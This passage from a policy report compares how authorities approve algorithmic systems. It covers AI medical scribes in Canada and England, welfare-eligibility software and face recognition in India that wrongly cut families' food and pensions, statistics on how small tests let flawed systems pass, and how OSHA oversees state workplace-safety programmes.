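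This comes closer to a planned split than anything else in Canadian policy on scribes. One group did the testing, so the 13 provinces and territories did not each have to, and Nova Scotia could still decide that one product would be easier to support than many. But the arrangement depended on federal money and voluntary cooperation, and the qualified list does not bind clinics that buy their own scribes.

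More than 6,000 clinicians registered within two days and more than 10,000 within two weeks, and several provinces and territories closed registration early. By June 2026 clinicians had used the scribes in more than 11.5 million appointments, at about 1.2 million a month.

An evaluation by a centre at Women's College Hospital in Toronto found that clinicians liked them:

- About 90% rated the tool valuable to their practice.
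- About 80% reported much less mental strain, and a similar share felt more engaged with their patients.
- Close to 70% reported a lighter administrative burden.
- About three-quarters said they saved time. Roughly a fifth of that group used it to see or take on more patients, which works out at about 15% of all the clinicians.

These are good reasons to keep funding scribes, and less burnout among family doctors would be very valuable. But the evidence comes from clinicians' own reports, and people who sign up for a free tool within days are likely to be enthusiasts. The institute's summary doesn't include how often the notes were wrong. If one note in 1,000 contained a serious mistake that the doctor missed, 11.5 million appointments would have produced about 11,500 such notes. Nobody knows the true rate, and measuring it would mean comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the appointments.

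Patients' choice is a separate concern. One participant at the institute's meeting described a doctor who declined to see a patient who had asked for the scribe to be off. Infoway's requirements and Ontario's list both concern the product, and neither level of government has an obvious way to find out how often this happens.

Others at the meeting disagreed about how far to centralise. Many saw 13 separate systems of purchasing and regulation as the main obstacle to wider use of health AI, and one suggested a single national buyer, like the one behind Canada's shipbuilding strategy. Another replied that the fragmentation reflects how the country shares power over health care, which purchasing reform would not change. A more modest proposal was to set national purchasing principles while the provinces continued to pay for and run the services. Infoway's programme suggests that this can work,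 at least when the product is popular and outside funding covers the first year.

### England's rule on scribes

In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, told hospitals and clinicians to use only AI scribes registered with the national medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices, according to Spence's audit. Vendors must also meet the service's clinical requirements for showing that their systems are accurate.

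Unlike Ontario's list, the rule applies throughout the health service, so a hospital cannot simply buy an unregistered product, and it gives scribes the legal status of devices, which brings duties for the manufacturer after the sale. However, Class I is the lowest risk class, and British manufacturers of most Class I devices assess their own compliance before registering. Registration alone would not have caught the wrong drug names in Ontario's test.

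If Canada copied the English rule, a scribe in Class I would still reach clinics without a federal review of its accuracy, because Health Canada requires licence applications only for devices in Class II or higher. Putting scribes in Class II would bring such a review, but it would delay a tool that many doctors want now.

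## India: state welfare algorithms without a national approval test

Ontario tested AI scribes, though the test was weak. Several Indian states use software to help decide who gets subsidised food or a pension. No national body has to test this software before use and, as in most American states, no authority has to approve it. The state that buys or builds the software also runs it and handles complaints.

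### A central entitlement and a state list

The National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles about two-thirds of India's 1.4 billion people to cheap grain. The central government sets how much grain each household gets and what share of each state's population the scheme covers. Each state writes its own criteria and decides which households qualify for a ration card.

The Act therefore splits power between two levels, but the central rules govern the benefit, not how accurately families are selected. Because coverage is limited, a family that cheats its way onto the list can take the place of a poorer one. This gives states good reason to check their lists, though families removed by mistake have equally good reason to object.

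In the southern state of Telangana, a family qualifies if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a car or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. Cars, jobs and businesses are usually recorded in some government database, so the state began checking those databases.

### How Samagra Vedika links records

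Posidex Technologies developed Telangana's software, Samagra Vedika, which draws on as many as 30 databases, including records of vehicles, property and electricity connections. The Hyderabad police first used it in 2016 to profile people of interest. The state also tried it on ration cards that year, and most state welfare schemes used it by 2018, according to the Al Jazeera investigation *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), published by the Pulitzer Center.

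The difficulty is that these databases have no reliable common identifier. Amnesty International (2024) found that names and addresses appear in all of them, while dates of birth and fathers' names appear only in some. Clerks also spell the same name in different ways. Samagra Vedika therefore relies on *entity resolution*, a technique for estimating whether two records describe the same person. Posidex has not disclosed its code, but Amnesty describes how such systems generally work:

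1. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every possible pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
2. Within each group, it scores how similar two records are, and a machine-learning model classifies the pair as a match or not.
3. It gathers the matching records into one profile.

When an official looks up an applicant, Samagra Vedika searches for evidence that the applicant fails an eligibility criterion, such as a registered car. If it finds a close enough match, it tags the applicant as ineligible.

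The system's safety depends on how closely two records must match to count as the same person, and neither the state nor the company has published that threshold. A strict cut-off misses car owners whose names a clerk misspelled, while a loose one merges the records of different people with similar names. David Nolan, an Amnesty researcher, told Al Jazeera that governments have an incentive to choose a loose cut-off because they have to justify the cost of the software by finding enough fraud.

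### One family's ration card

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. Their old card let the couple buy up to 12 kg of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees.

1. In 2016 the authorities cancelled the card. She applied to renew it and waited four years for an answer.
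2. In 2021 they refused, because Samagra Vedika had linked Syed Ali to a car that belonged to a man named Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband was then dying of cancer.
3. A charity helped her trace the car's registration number to its real owner, and she took the proof to the officials.
4. They accepted that the software was wrong. Then they refused her again, on the ground that the family earned too much, which Al Jazeera found was untrue.
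5. Her case went to the Supreme Court. In January 2024, more than seven years after losing the card, she still had no subsidised food.

The false match explains the refusal in 2021. The cause of the original cancellation is less clear, because the state had only just started trying the software on ration cards.

Officials could overrule Samagra Vedika at step 2, but only if they gave reasons and evidence, while accepting its result required no explanation. Under Colorado's new law, by contrast, a human reviewer must not simply default to the software's output. Nobody visited Bismillah Bee's home, where an official could have seen that there was no car.

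Maher Bee, also in Hyderabad, applied for a card in 2018. Officials rejected the application three years later because of a car, although her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive. In November 2023 Telangana's High Court found her eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones.

### How many cancellations were wrong?

Telangana told its High Court that it had cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards since 2014, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*. Some of these cancellations predate Samagra Vedika, so it cannot have caused them all. The Caravan attributes the cancellations to a search for duplicates using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. Nobody has published a breakdown by cause.

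S.Q. Masood, an activist, sued on behalf of the excluded families. The High Court dismissed the case because the state had lifted its pandemic lockdown, but the Supreme Court disagreed. *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reported that the judges told the state, "It is not a luxury litigation." On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the court ordered field checks of every card that the state had cancelled under central directives issued in 2016. It also told the state's most senior official to explain what checks, if any, the state had made before cancelling the cards.

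The central government had issued directives pushing for a clean-up of the lists, and Telangana chose the method. The state considered 17 parameters, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. The newspaper puts the number of cancelled cards at 2.1 million, while the court's order refers to 1.9 million.

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-checking and decided 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those decided. The applicants were people who thought they had a case, so this rate doesn't quite support Al Jazeera's claim that the state wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards. The approvals amount to only 0.8% of the 1.9 million cards.

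The true share could be between those two figures or above both. Some families who never applied had died, moved or owned a car, but others may not have heard about the re-check or may have given up. Some refusals may also have been wrong, as Bismillah Bee's second one was. The court had ordered a check of every card, which would have shown the true share. A random sample of a few thousand households would have been nearly as good and far cheaper.

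### Haryana: recorded as dead

Haryana, a state next to Delhi, built its system without a contractor. Since 2020 the state has required families to have a Parivar Pehchan Patra, or family identity number, to get welfare. The database behind it links birth and death registers, tax returns, payrolls, land records and electricity bills. By July 2023 it had cost about 1.04 billion rupees ($12.5 million).

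Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), a written answer from the chief minister to the state assembly, lists the ways the state verifies a family's income. Most are electronic, and one estimates income from electricity use. The state also uses local committees, each made up of a government employee, a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student. Each member estimates the family's income separately, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produces the final figure using logic that the answer does not explain.

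Officials stopped the pension of Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, because the database listed her income as 600,000 rupees a year. It listed the same income for her nine-year-old granddaughter. According to Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024), the district office would not correct the entry without an income certificate, which the family could not get until the entry was corrected.

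The best-known error did not involve machine learning at all. In August 2023 the chief minister at the time, Manohar Lal Khattar, explained to the assembly how living people came to be dead in the database (Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023) gives the full statement):

1. A relative registers a death online and has to enter the dead person's Aadhaar number.
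2. Some relatives enter their own number by mistake.
3. The family database receives the entry automatically and marks the owner of that number as dead.
4. The owner has to file a "mark as alive" request, and the district office checks in person that they are alive.

A test of the matching software would have missed this, because the number matched. The state needed to test the whole process, including the form that relatives fill in. Comparing the name on the death entry with the name attached to the Aadhaar number would probably have caught most of these mistakes.

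Ram Chander and Ompati, a couple aged 60, lost their pensions in March 2022 because the database listed both as dead. In May Ram Chander submitted a sworn statement that they were alive. The family database showed them as alive in July, but another government database did not, and the couple had to appear in person at the district office. Their payments resumed about six months after they had stopped.

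Dhuli Chand, aged 102, got faster results through publicity. After his family had visited district offices at least ten times, he rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession in September 2022, with a placard announcing that he was alive. The authorities then admitted their mistake and released his pension.

### What the corrections add up to

Both states have published figures on decisions that they later reversed. They differ widely, and so do their denominators.

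| Decisions the state re-examined | Reversed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana ration cards, re-check applications decided by July 2022 | 15,471 | 205,734 | 7.5% |
| Haryana ration cards stopped in December 2022 | 130,068 | 960,235 | 14% |
| Haryana pensions of all kinds, stopped to February 2023 | 67,614 | 104,655 | 65% |
| Haryana old-age pensions, stopped to August 2023 | 44,050 | 63,353 | 70% |

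The third row comes from another written answer, also titled *Survey of Eligible Families* (Haryana Vidhan Sabha, 2023), and one district skews its figures. Yamunanagar accounted for 37,988 of the stopped pensions, and the state restored 90% of those, which looks like one bad batch of data. In the rest of Haryana, the state restored almost exactly half. The answer about ration cards gives a much lower number of stopped pensions, 21,034 since May 2022, and neither answer explains the difference.

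Haryana's pension figures are much worse than its ration card figures, partly because the two kinds of cases were rechecked differently. The state reissued ration cards only to families who asked for re-verification. Even a reversal rate of one half is very high for a system that stops an old person's income before checking.

The chief minister gave a smaller figure for living people marked as dead. Between July 2021 and August 2023, there were 7,583 requests to be marked as alive, of which officials had settled 7,423. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Number Pension Beneficiaries* gives a total of 436,282 pensions that Haryana stopped because of a recorded death from 2019 to December 2023. Dividing the requests by this total would be meaningless, because the requests cover everyone in the database, not just pensioners, and the periods differ.

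The state's evidence on the remaining cases is also weaker than it sounds. The chief minister said that the register of deaths had "conclusively proven" 17,661 of the 19,303 people whose old-age pensions were not restored to be dead. Given their age, most of the 17,661 probably were dead, but the register alone can't prove it, because relatives had been entering the wrong Aadhaar numbers in online death records of this kind.

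The errors continued after the state had explained them. Mahavir Singh, 73, discovered in July 2025 that the family database listed him as dead, according to The Tribune's *Pension predicament*. In another district, a clerical error marked 52 people as dead. They waited a year to get their pensions back and had received only one month's money when The Tribune reported it. In July 2026 the state announced that inspectors would go door to door to re-check about 400,000 cancelled ration cards, according to the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026).

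### The governments' defence

Officials in both states argue that the old system was worse, and they have some evidence. Before the software, local officials decided who was poor, and some sold their approval or listed friends. Haryana's 2007 survey of poor households collapsed after public protest and lawsuits. Lawyers told the courts that public servants and big landowners held cards meant for the poor.

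Khattar's successor as chief minister, Nayab Singh Saini, gave another example in February 2026. In 2011 Haryana began paying pensions into bank accounts instead of in cash. In 16 districts 1,598,126 people were on the rolls, but only 1,144,098 accounts were opened, and Saini called the difference of 454,028 fake beneficiaries (Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026)). Some surely were, but others may have been too frail to get to a bank, so that figure is an upper limit on the fraud.

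Haryana's strongest argument is that the database also finds eligible people who have never applied. By August 2023, 103,828 old people had started receiving a pension because the state contacted them first. The number of ration cards for the poor rose from 2.70 million in January 2022 to 3.66 million in August 2023, despite the mass cancellation in between. Saini makes the same point about pensions, which more than two million old people now receive. Critics of the system should count these large gains, but they don't help a widow whom the database wrongly lists as rich.

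When the state offered new pensions, 18,871 people turned them down because it had verified their details incorrectly. Khattar told the assembly in August 2023 that this was "only" 10.1% of everyone the database had put forward. That figure is the closest either state has come to publishing an error rate.

Jayesh Ranjan, Telangana's senior official for information technology, told Al Jazeera that the earlier in-person checks were opaque and corrupt. The state has also said that the software links a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. It did not specify what the cases were, but 5% of the 1.86 million cancelled cards would be about 93,000 households.

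Ranjan also told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, that the software was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, compared with 84% before. That figure measures how much fraud the software catches, but not how many eligible families it rejects. Suppose a state checks a million households, of which 100,000 are ineligible. Software that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 95,000 ineligible households and 45,000 eligible ones, so almost a third of the households it flagged would be eligible.

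Posidex advertises on its website that its software saves "a few hundred crores" (several billion rupees) a year, but gives no supporting data. A cancelled card saves the state the same amount whether or not the family was cheating. To know what the software really saves, Telangana would have to subtract the savings from wrongly cancelled cards, which it has never properly counted.

Fraud also continued after Telangana adopted the software. The national auditor's *Report of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India* (2025) covers the state's spending up to March 2022 and includes a section on subsidised rice collected by ineligible people. Hyderabad Mail reported that the rice was worth 1.35 billion rupees and went to 83,545 ineligible or dead people. So after years of using Samagra Vedika to stop ineligible people from receiving benefits, Telangana was still giving benefits to some of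 them while denying benefits to some eligible people.

### Who approved the software?

Telangana bought Samagra Vedika through an open tender, as it does other software. Ranjan said that departments had checked it on samples in several places and found "very high levels of accuracy". The state has not published those checks, the size of the samples or the highest error rate it would have accepted. It refused requests made under India's freedom of information law for the source code, saying the company had rights over it.

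Amnesty tried to test the software but had to stop because it could not get access, so it could only describe how entity resolution works in general. Even testing a copy would have shown only part of the problem, because the errors also depend on Telangana's records and on how willing officials are to overrule the result.

The central government came closest to endorsing Samagra Vedika in its Economic Survey of 2019, which praised the system as a model. According to Amnesty, similar databases followed in Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir. The survey's praise was a poor substitute for a test, and it may have made other governments less likely to ask for one.

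Haryana's legislature passed a law on the family database in September 2021, about a year after families first had to use it. The law covers privacy, what data the state may hold and how to update them. The state says its High Court has dismissed two challenges. The law gives the database a democratic mandate that Telangana's Samagra Vedika lacks, but nobody had to show how often the database was wrong before officials used it to stop a pension.

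Haryana did build a large system for complaints. By February 2024 it had received 8.4 million requests to correct data and dealt with 8.05 million, with a target of 30 days for each (Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Correction in Parivar Pehchan ID*). Many were routine, such as a new phone number. The system could have produced a useful error rate if the state had separated its own mistakes from routine updates and published monthly totals.

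### A face scan that the centre required

In its nutrition programme, the central government did impose a technology on every state. The programme gives packets of food, called take-home rations, to pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children through *anganwadis*, local childcare centres. The central government pays part of the cost and the states run the programme. In March 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that there were "no entry barriers for any beneficiary" (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

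Two months later, on 30 May, the Ministry of Women and Child Development made face recognition compulsory in its Poshan Tracker app. It had piloted the feature in August 2024 and made it optional nationwide that December (NewKerala). From 1 July 2025 workers had to use it before handing over take-home rations, and from 1 August to register anyone new (PTI news agency, in Eastern Mirror, 2025). The ministry updated the app to enforce the order, according to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*.

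To register at the counter, the woman proves her identity through Aadhaar and has her photograph taken live. Each time she collects food, the worker takes a new picture, and the app compares it with the one from registration.

BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes a worker, Meena, helping a woman named Avni whose picture didn't match the stored one. Meena told her to keep her face straight, blink once and perhaps cover her head with her scarf, as she had in the stored photograph. Many workers also have old phones. Gowramma Patil, from Karnataka, held hers up at a workers' meeting in Bengaluru in July 2025 (South First, *In Karnataka anganwadis facial recognition tech is disrupting ration delivery*, 2025). The ministry had presented the feature as a way to reduce the workers' workload.

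Unions had warned that the scans would fail women whose faces change during pregnancy or illness. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* reports that failed scans left thousands of pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children without food. Government data showed that nearly half of the eligible people had not received rations through the system by the end of 2025, though workers may have given some of them food without a successful scan, and others may not have come to collect it.

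By June 2026 nearly 98% of beneficiaries had completed the identity check and face verification, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The ministry gave no figures for people whose food it had delayed or denied because a check failed. The 98% figure doesn't measure those failures, because a woman who registered in January can still fail a scan in June. If the share applies to all 47.3 million people BOOM says the programme serves, close to a million had not completed the checks.

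India had no approval test whether states or the centre chose the software. Telangana and Haryana chose their own and had no higher authority to check it. In the nutrition programme, the centre chose for every state, and neither states nor childcare workers could switch off the scans when they saw them failing. A pilot came before the order, but the ministry has not published how often the scan rejected the right person.

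### National guidelines and a state scorecard

In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released its *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The ministry's top official wrote in the foreword that the framework should help protect vulnerable groups from biased algorithms. The guidelines rest on seven principles and what the government calls a "techno-legal" approach, which means building safeguards into the technology as well as writing rules.

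The guidelines also propose creating an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the ministry announced an AI Governance and Economic Group, India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy between ministries, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*.

None of this binds the states, because the guidelines are a policy document rather than a statute. *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners, describes their governance measures as voluntary. A body that coordinates central ministries has no obvious power over software that Telangana bought for its own officials. Bismillah Bee could not have used the guidelines to demand a visit to her home, but the Supreme Court's order did require field checks.

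The centre has other ways to influence the states. It pays for most of the subsidised grain, and the face recognition order shows that it can change how 36 states and territories hand out food within weeks. It could require a field check before a state cancels a ration card because of a software match. It could also require each state to re-check a random sample of cancelled cards every year and publish the results. Neither rule would need a new law on AI or take the choice of software away from the states.

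Tamil Nadu has written its own standard. Its 2020 policy on safe and ethical AI includes a scorecard called DEEP-MAX, which scores AI systems on criteria such as fairness, privacy, protection against misuse and openness to audit. Departments are supposed to assess a system before releasing it to the public, early enough to stop a bad one. This is closer to deployment approval than anything in Telangana or Haryana.

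As Ontario's competition showed, a good total on a scorecard can hide a failure on the one thing that matters to a family, which is whether the software has identified the right person. The state would also be scoring its own systems. Publishing the scores would reduce both problems, and the obvious place to start is Makkal ID, Tamil Nadu's version of the family database.

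## How one standard produces different safety thresholds

A national approval test might have caught some of the errors in Telangana and Haryana, but it would not have made every Indian state equally strict. An authority's safety threshold is the level of error or risk above which it refuses approval. Some authorities write that level down, but often it follows from how they score applications, without anyone having chosen it.

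### Where approvals diverge

Safety thresholds can differ because the law classifies the same product differently. England registers AI scribes as medical devices, while Canada mostly treats them as paperwork software, so a device regulator reviews the program in one country and a purchasing agency reviews it in the other. Authorities that agree on the category may still weight the same criteria differently. Ontario's scoring gave the accuracy of a scribe's notes about 4% of the points.

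Subnational authorities may also accept different evidence. Vancouver Coastal Health put stroke software into three hospitals after a national panel had found too little evidence to recommend it. Tolerance of error can vary even within one office. When Utah signed with Doctronic, it required no particular rate of agreement with doctors, but it later required 95% for pilots like Nolla's. Checks after approval also differ. California could suspend Cruise's permits in 2023, but Texas could not because it had not issued any.

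These differences can arise without anyone breaking a rule. They also add up, because an authority that accepts weak evidence and then does few checks after approval has little chance of catching its mistakes.

### How chance approves a bad system

Authorities that agreed on all of these points would still reach different answers, because a test only samples a system's behaviour. Suppose a standard allows an error rate of at most 5%, and a system's true rate is 6%, so it should fail. An authority tests it on 100 items and approves it if it makes five errors or fewer.

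The chance of exactly *k* errors is

C(100, *k*) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items go wrong. For five errors, that is 75,287,520 × 0.06⁵ × 0.94⁹⁵, or 16.4%. For zero to four errors, the chances are 0.2%, 1.3%, 4.1%, 8.6% and 13.4%. Together they come to about 44%, so the system passes nearly half the time.

If ten authorities test it separately, each with its own 100 items, the probability that all ten refuse it is 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%. The probability that at least one approves it is therefore about 99.7%. The table shows how this changes with a stricter pass mark or a longer test, and gives the results for a system that meets the standard, with a true rate of 4%.

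| Test | 6% system passes one authority | 6% system passes at least one of ten | 4% system passes one authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, at most 5 errors | 44% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 100 items, at most 2 errors | 6% | 44% | 23% |
| 1,000 items, at most 50 errors | 10% | 65% | 95% |

This becomes serious under mutual recognition, where each authority must accept the others' approvals, because one lucky pass then opens all ten markets. Without mutual recognition, about four of the ten authorities would approve the 6% system, and it would stay off the market in the other six. Under mutual recognition, adding more authorities makes the combined test more lenient, even though the total amount of testing increases.

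If the ten authorities pooled the results of their 100-item tests and made one decision on all 1,000, the bad system's chance of approval would fall from 99.7% to 10%, with no extra testing. The good system would also benefit. Raising the pass mark on the 100-item test would be a poor substitute, because it would lead to the good system being rejected more than three times out of four.

The calculation assumes that each authority draws its own items at random. If all ten used the same questions, they would nearly always agree, but vendors could eventually train on the questions. A firm can also get several draws by reapplying to the same authority. Three attempts give the 6% system a better than 80% chance of passing at least once, unless the authority counts the earlier failures. A pooled average can hide a local problem, such as a 3% error rate in city clinics and 9% in rural ones, so authorities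 that pool results should still report them by place.

### When a state means to be more lenient

Some states choose different thresholds because they value access differently, even when they all know a tool's error rate. Suppose a stroke tool misses 8% of blocked arteries. A state where specialists read every scan within minutes could reasonably refuse it, but a state whose rural hospitals have no specialist at night could accept it because patients there would otherwise wait longer for a diagnosis.

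Rubenstein defends such variation, arguing that policy divides between governments often reflect "legitimate disagreements about what good outcomes should look like". Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a more limited defence from one strand of economic theory, which holds that the most local government able to manage an issue should govern it, provided that it bears the full effects of its own policy.

That condition often fails for AI because the harm can spread beyond the place that accepted the risk. When a state allows a riskier tool in its own clinics, most of the harm falls on its own residents. But a patient may take a faulty note to a doctor elsewhere, a driverless lorry can cross the state line, and an app registered in one Chinese province serves the whole country. People harmed elsewhere never accepted the extra risk and cannot vote out the officials who did. Under mutual recognition,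 a lenient state can set the rule for everyone, much as a strict state can with frontier models.

An authority can show that its leniency is deliberate by writing down and explaining its threshold before the test. Ontario could not have done this for scribes, because its leniency on accuracy seems to have been a by-product of the scoring.

### Workplace safety: "at least as effective"

In American workplace safety, a central body has long tried to hold states to one standard. Under a 1970 law, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces rules on hazards such as falls and dust. A state may take over this work if its programme is "at least as effective" as the federal one, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run programmes that cover both private companies and government workers, according to the National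 Law Review.

US federal law sets minimum workplace safety standards, and many states exceed them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed 22 state programmes for its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013). Seventeen reported standards that differed in substance from federal OSHA standards or covered hazards with no federal standard.

Rules are fairly easy to compare. When OSHA issues a new standard, a state normally has six months to adopt it or an equally effective one, or 30 days if it is an emergency standard.

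Enforcement is harder to compare. OSHA reviews each state every year and reads case files on site every second year. It tracks activities, such as how quickly inspectors respond to complaints and how many serious violations they find per inspection. For many of these measures, the acceptable range is within 20% of the three-year national average. OSHA looks more closely at a state outside the range but does not automatically fail it.

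Auditors have criticised this method for decades. GAO's *Improvements Needed in Monitoring State Plans for Occupational Safety and Health* found that OSHA had not set acceptable performance levels for states. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* counted 115 activities that OSHA measured. OSHA assumed that a state had to use similar activities to be equally effective, although few studies had examined which activities worked.

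The problem remained when the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are At Least As Effective* (2011) reported that OSHA had neither defined effectiveness nor measured the effect of its own enforcement. OSHA therefore had no baseline for judging the states. It agreed with the intent of the recommendations but replied that relying only on outcomes would be "extremely problematic". That is fair, since injury rates also move with the economy, but activity counts can mislead badly too. Nevada was getting favourable federal reports while the press criticised its handling of 25 workplace deaths, and a special review in 2009 then found significant problems.

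### What the federal reviews found

OSHA's *FY 2024 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation (FAME) Report* (2025) on Arizona and its report of the same title on South Carolina show how far two states can deviate from the same benchmarks.

| Average in fiscal year 2024 | Acceptable | Arizona | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days to begin inspecting after a complaint | 7 | 43 | 70 |
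| Working days to begin investigating a complaint | 3 in Arizona, 5 in South Carolina | 111 | 64 |
| Days to issue a citation, safety cases | 45–67 | 98 | 68 |
| Days to issue a citation, health cases | 54–81 | 93 | 87 |

South Carolina's 70 days are counted from when a complaint arrives. If the count starts when the office has all the information it needs, the average is about seven days, so the office can look prompt or much too slow depending on when the count starts.

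South Carolina's inspectors also found no violation in 69% of health inspections, above the acceptable range of 35% to 53%. The workplaces may have been safe, the state may have chosen the wrong ones to inspect, or inspectors may have missed hazards. OSHA recommended better targeting and more training, which would address the last two possibilities. Yet the state's injury rate was 20% below the national average. That could reflect good enforcement, a safer mix of industries or poor reporting, so the review doesn't show whether South Carolina's workers are less protected than workers elsewhere.

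States also help set some of their own benchmarks. Arizona carried out 616 inspections, its most since 2017, but its goal was 1,175. It has since negotiated a more attainable goal with OSHA.

The number of problems OSHA lists in its reviews varies widely. For fiscal year 2024, its New York report has 14 findings on a programme that covers only government workers, and its Puerto Rico report has 13, while its *Minnesota FY 2024 Follow up FAME Report* (2025) has one continuing observation. Different regional offices prepare these reviews, with San Francisco covering Arizona and Atlanta covering South Carolina, so some of the variation may come from differences between reviewers.

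### Threatening to take power back

A state programme starts with initial approval, during which federal inspectors can still work alongside the state's. After at least three years, OSHA may grant final approval and give up that power. OSHA can regain the power only if it revokes final approval or the state agrees to surrender that approval.

In 2012, Arizona's legislature required fall protection in home building only from a height of 15 feet, while the federal rule started at 6 feet, according to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2022). After two years of meetings, OSHA proposed revocation. Arizona returned to the federal rule after OSHA formally rejected the state's version in 2015, but by then builders had worked for several years with less protection.

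In April 2022 OSHA again proposed revoking its final approval of Arizona's state plan, citing low penalties, late adoption of standards and the state's failure to adopt a Covid-19 rule for health care. Arizona was reporting corrections by July. It adopted the missing standards and passed a law tying its penalties to federal levels, according to OSHA's 2023 notice withdrawing the proposal.

The threat worked twice, both times on things OSHA could check by reading them. It did much less for enforcement. When OSHA dropped the second proposal in February 2023, it knew of reports that Arizona's inspections were declining, but these had not been part of the proposal, according to its press release (OSHA, 2023). Six months later, OSHA began a special study of the state, which found more than 1,000 complaints that Arizona had not properly processed.

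OSHA has not treated every state alike. South Carolina has never adopted the 2016 federal penalty increase and has sued over the requirement to do so. In December 2023 a union petitioned OSHA to withdraw its approval of the state's programme, and OSHA refused. GAO had reported ten years earlier that OSHA had no specific point at which it would consider taking power back.

### Do firms seek out the laxest approver?

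A common worry about delegated regulation is that firms apply wherever approval is easiest, and that authorities then lower their thresholds to attract them. This can happen only if authorities differ in strictness and firms can choose the more lenient ones.

Banking provides good evidence that supervisors differ in strictness. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining at intervals fixed by law. Because both supervisors rate the same banks, a gap between their ratings cannot simply reflect one having worse banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision, and bank failures were more common in states with lenient supervisors. The paper's published version adds that state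 supervisors partly offset the federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

State supervisors disputed the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported a complaint that it was biased because two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system. The concern is reasonable, but the ratings are confidential, so outside researchers needed collaborators with access. The legally fixed rotation also limits how much the authors' sympathies could have shaped the comparison. Federal supervisors' more frequent downgrades do not prove that they judged better, but the pattern of failures suggests that leniency did harm.

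Construction enforcement shows a similar pattern. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* found that state safety inspectors used traditional enforcement tools more sparingly than federal inspectors did. Morantz's *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* found that repeat inspections significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement. But states choose whether to run their own programmes, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between supervisors of the same bank.

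None of these studies shows firms shopping for a lenient authority. The banks in the rotation could not choose their examiner, and a builder cannot move a Phoenix building site to another state, so the authorities were lenient without having to compete for applicants. Agarwal and colleagues attribute some of the differences between states to the influence of local industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff, and both could affect an AI approver too.

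Shopping for a lenient approver is more plausible where firms can choose who approves their product and the approval is valid in other jurisdictions, as with Europe's notified bodies. The fake-hip sting showed that such shopping is possible there, but not how often firms try it. Shopping is therefore a greater concern for product certificates than for a state choosing software for its own hospitals.

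### What each remedy would cost

A minimum score on each critical criterion would stop a vendor from making up for inaccurate notes with points for having a local office. The rule is easy to introduce, but an authority has to decide which criteria are critical and will have to reject some products that do well on everything else. The case for it rests on the arithmetic of Ontario's scoring, because nobody has yet measured results under the new rule. A minimum score also would not make a test as small as Ontario's reliable.

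A shared laboratory, or at least shared results, would directly address the role of luck in test results. The binomial calculation supports this approach, and Canada's national scribe programme shows that provinces will accept common testing when federal money pays for it. Somebody would still have to assemble perhaps 1,000 well-labelled cases and keep them away from vendors. Any flaw in the laboratory's test would affect every state at once, so local checks would remain necessary, as they are in breast screening.

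Publishing reasons takes staff time, and companies may object that it exposes trade secrets. The most useful reports would give the threshold, the number of test items, the errors and any earlier refusals, so that other authorities could combine the results with their own. Publication alone does not ensure that problems are corrected. OSHA publishes its reviews, yet the finding about South Carolina's health inspections has appeared in every one since fiscal year 2019.

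Audits of the approvers are better supported by evidence, because reading case files has repeatedly revealed problems that did not show up in summary figures. After Nevada, OSHA added case files to its reviews. In July 2025 California's state auditor reported critical weaknesses after examining 60 files from the state's own programme, according to Mondaq's *California State Auditor Reports Critical Weaknesses in Cal/OSHA's Processes*. The National Law Review describes that programme as among the most active enforcers in the country, so auditors should also examine states that look strict.

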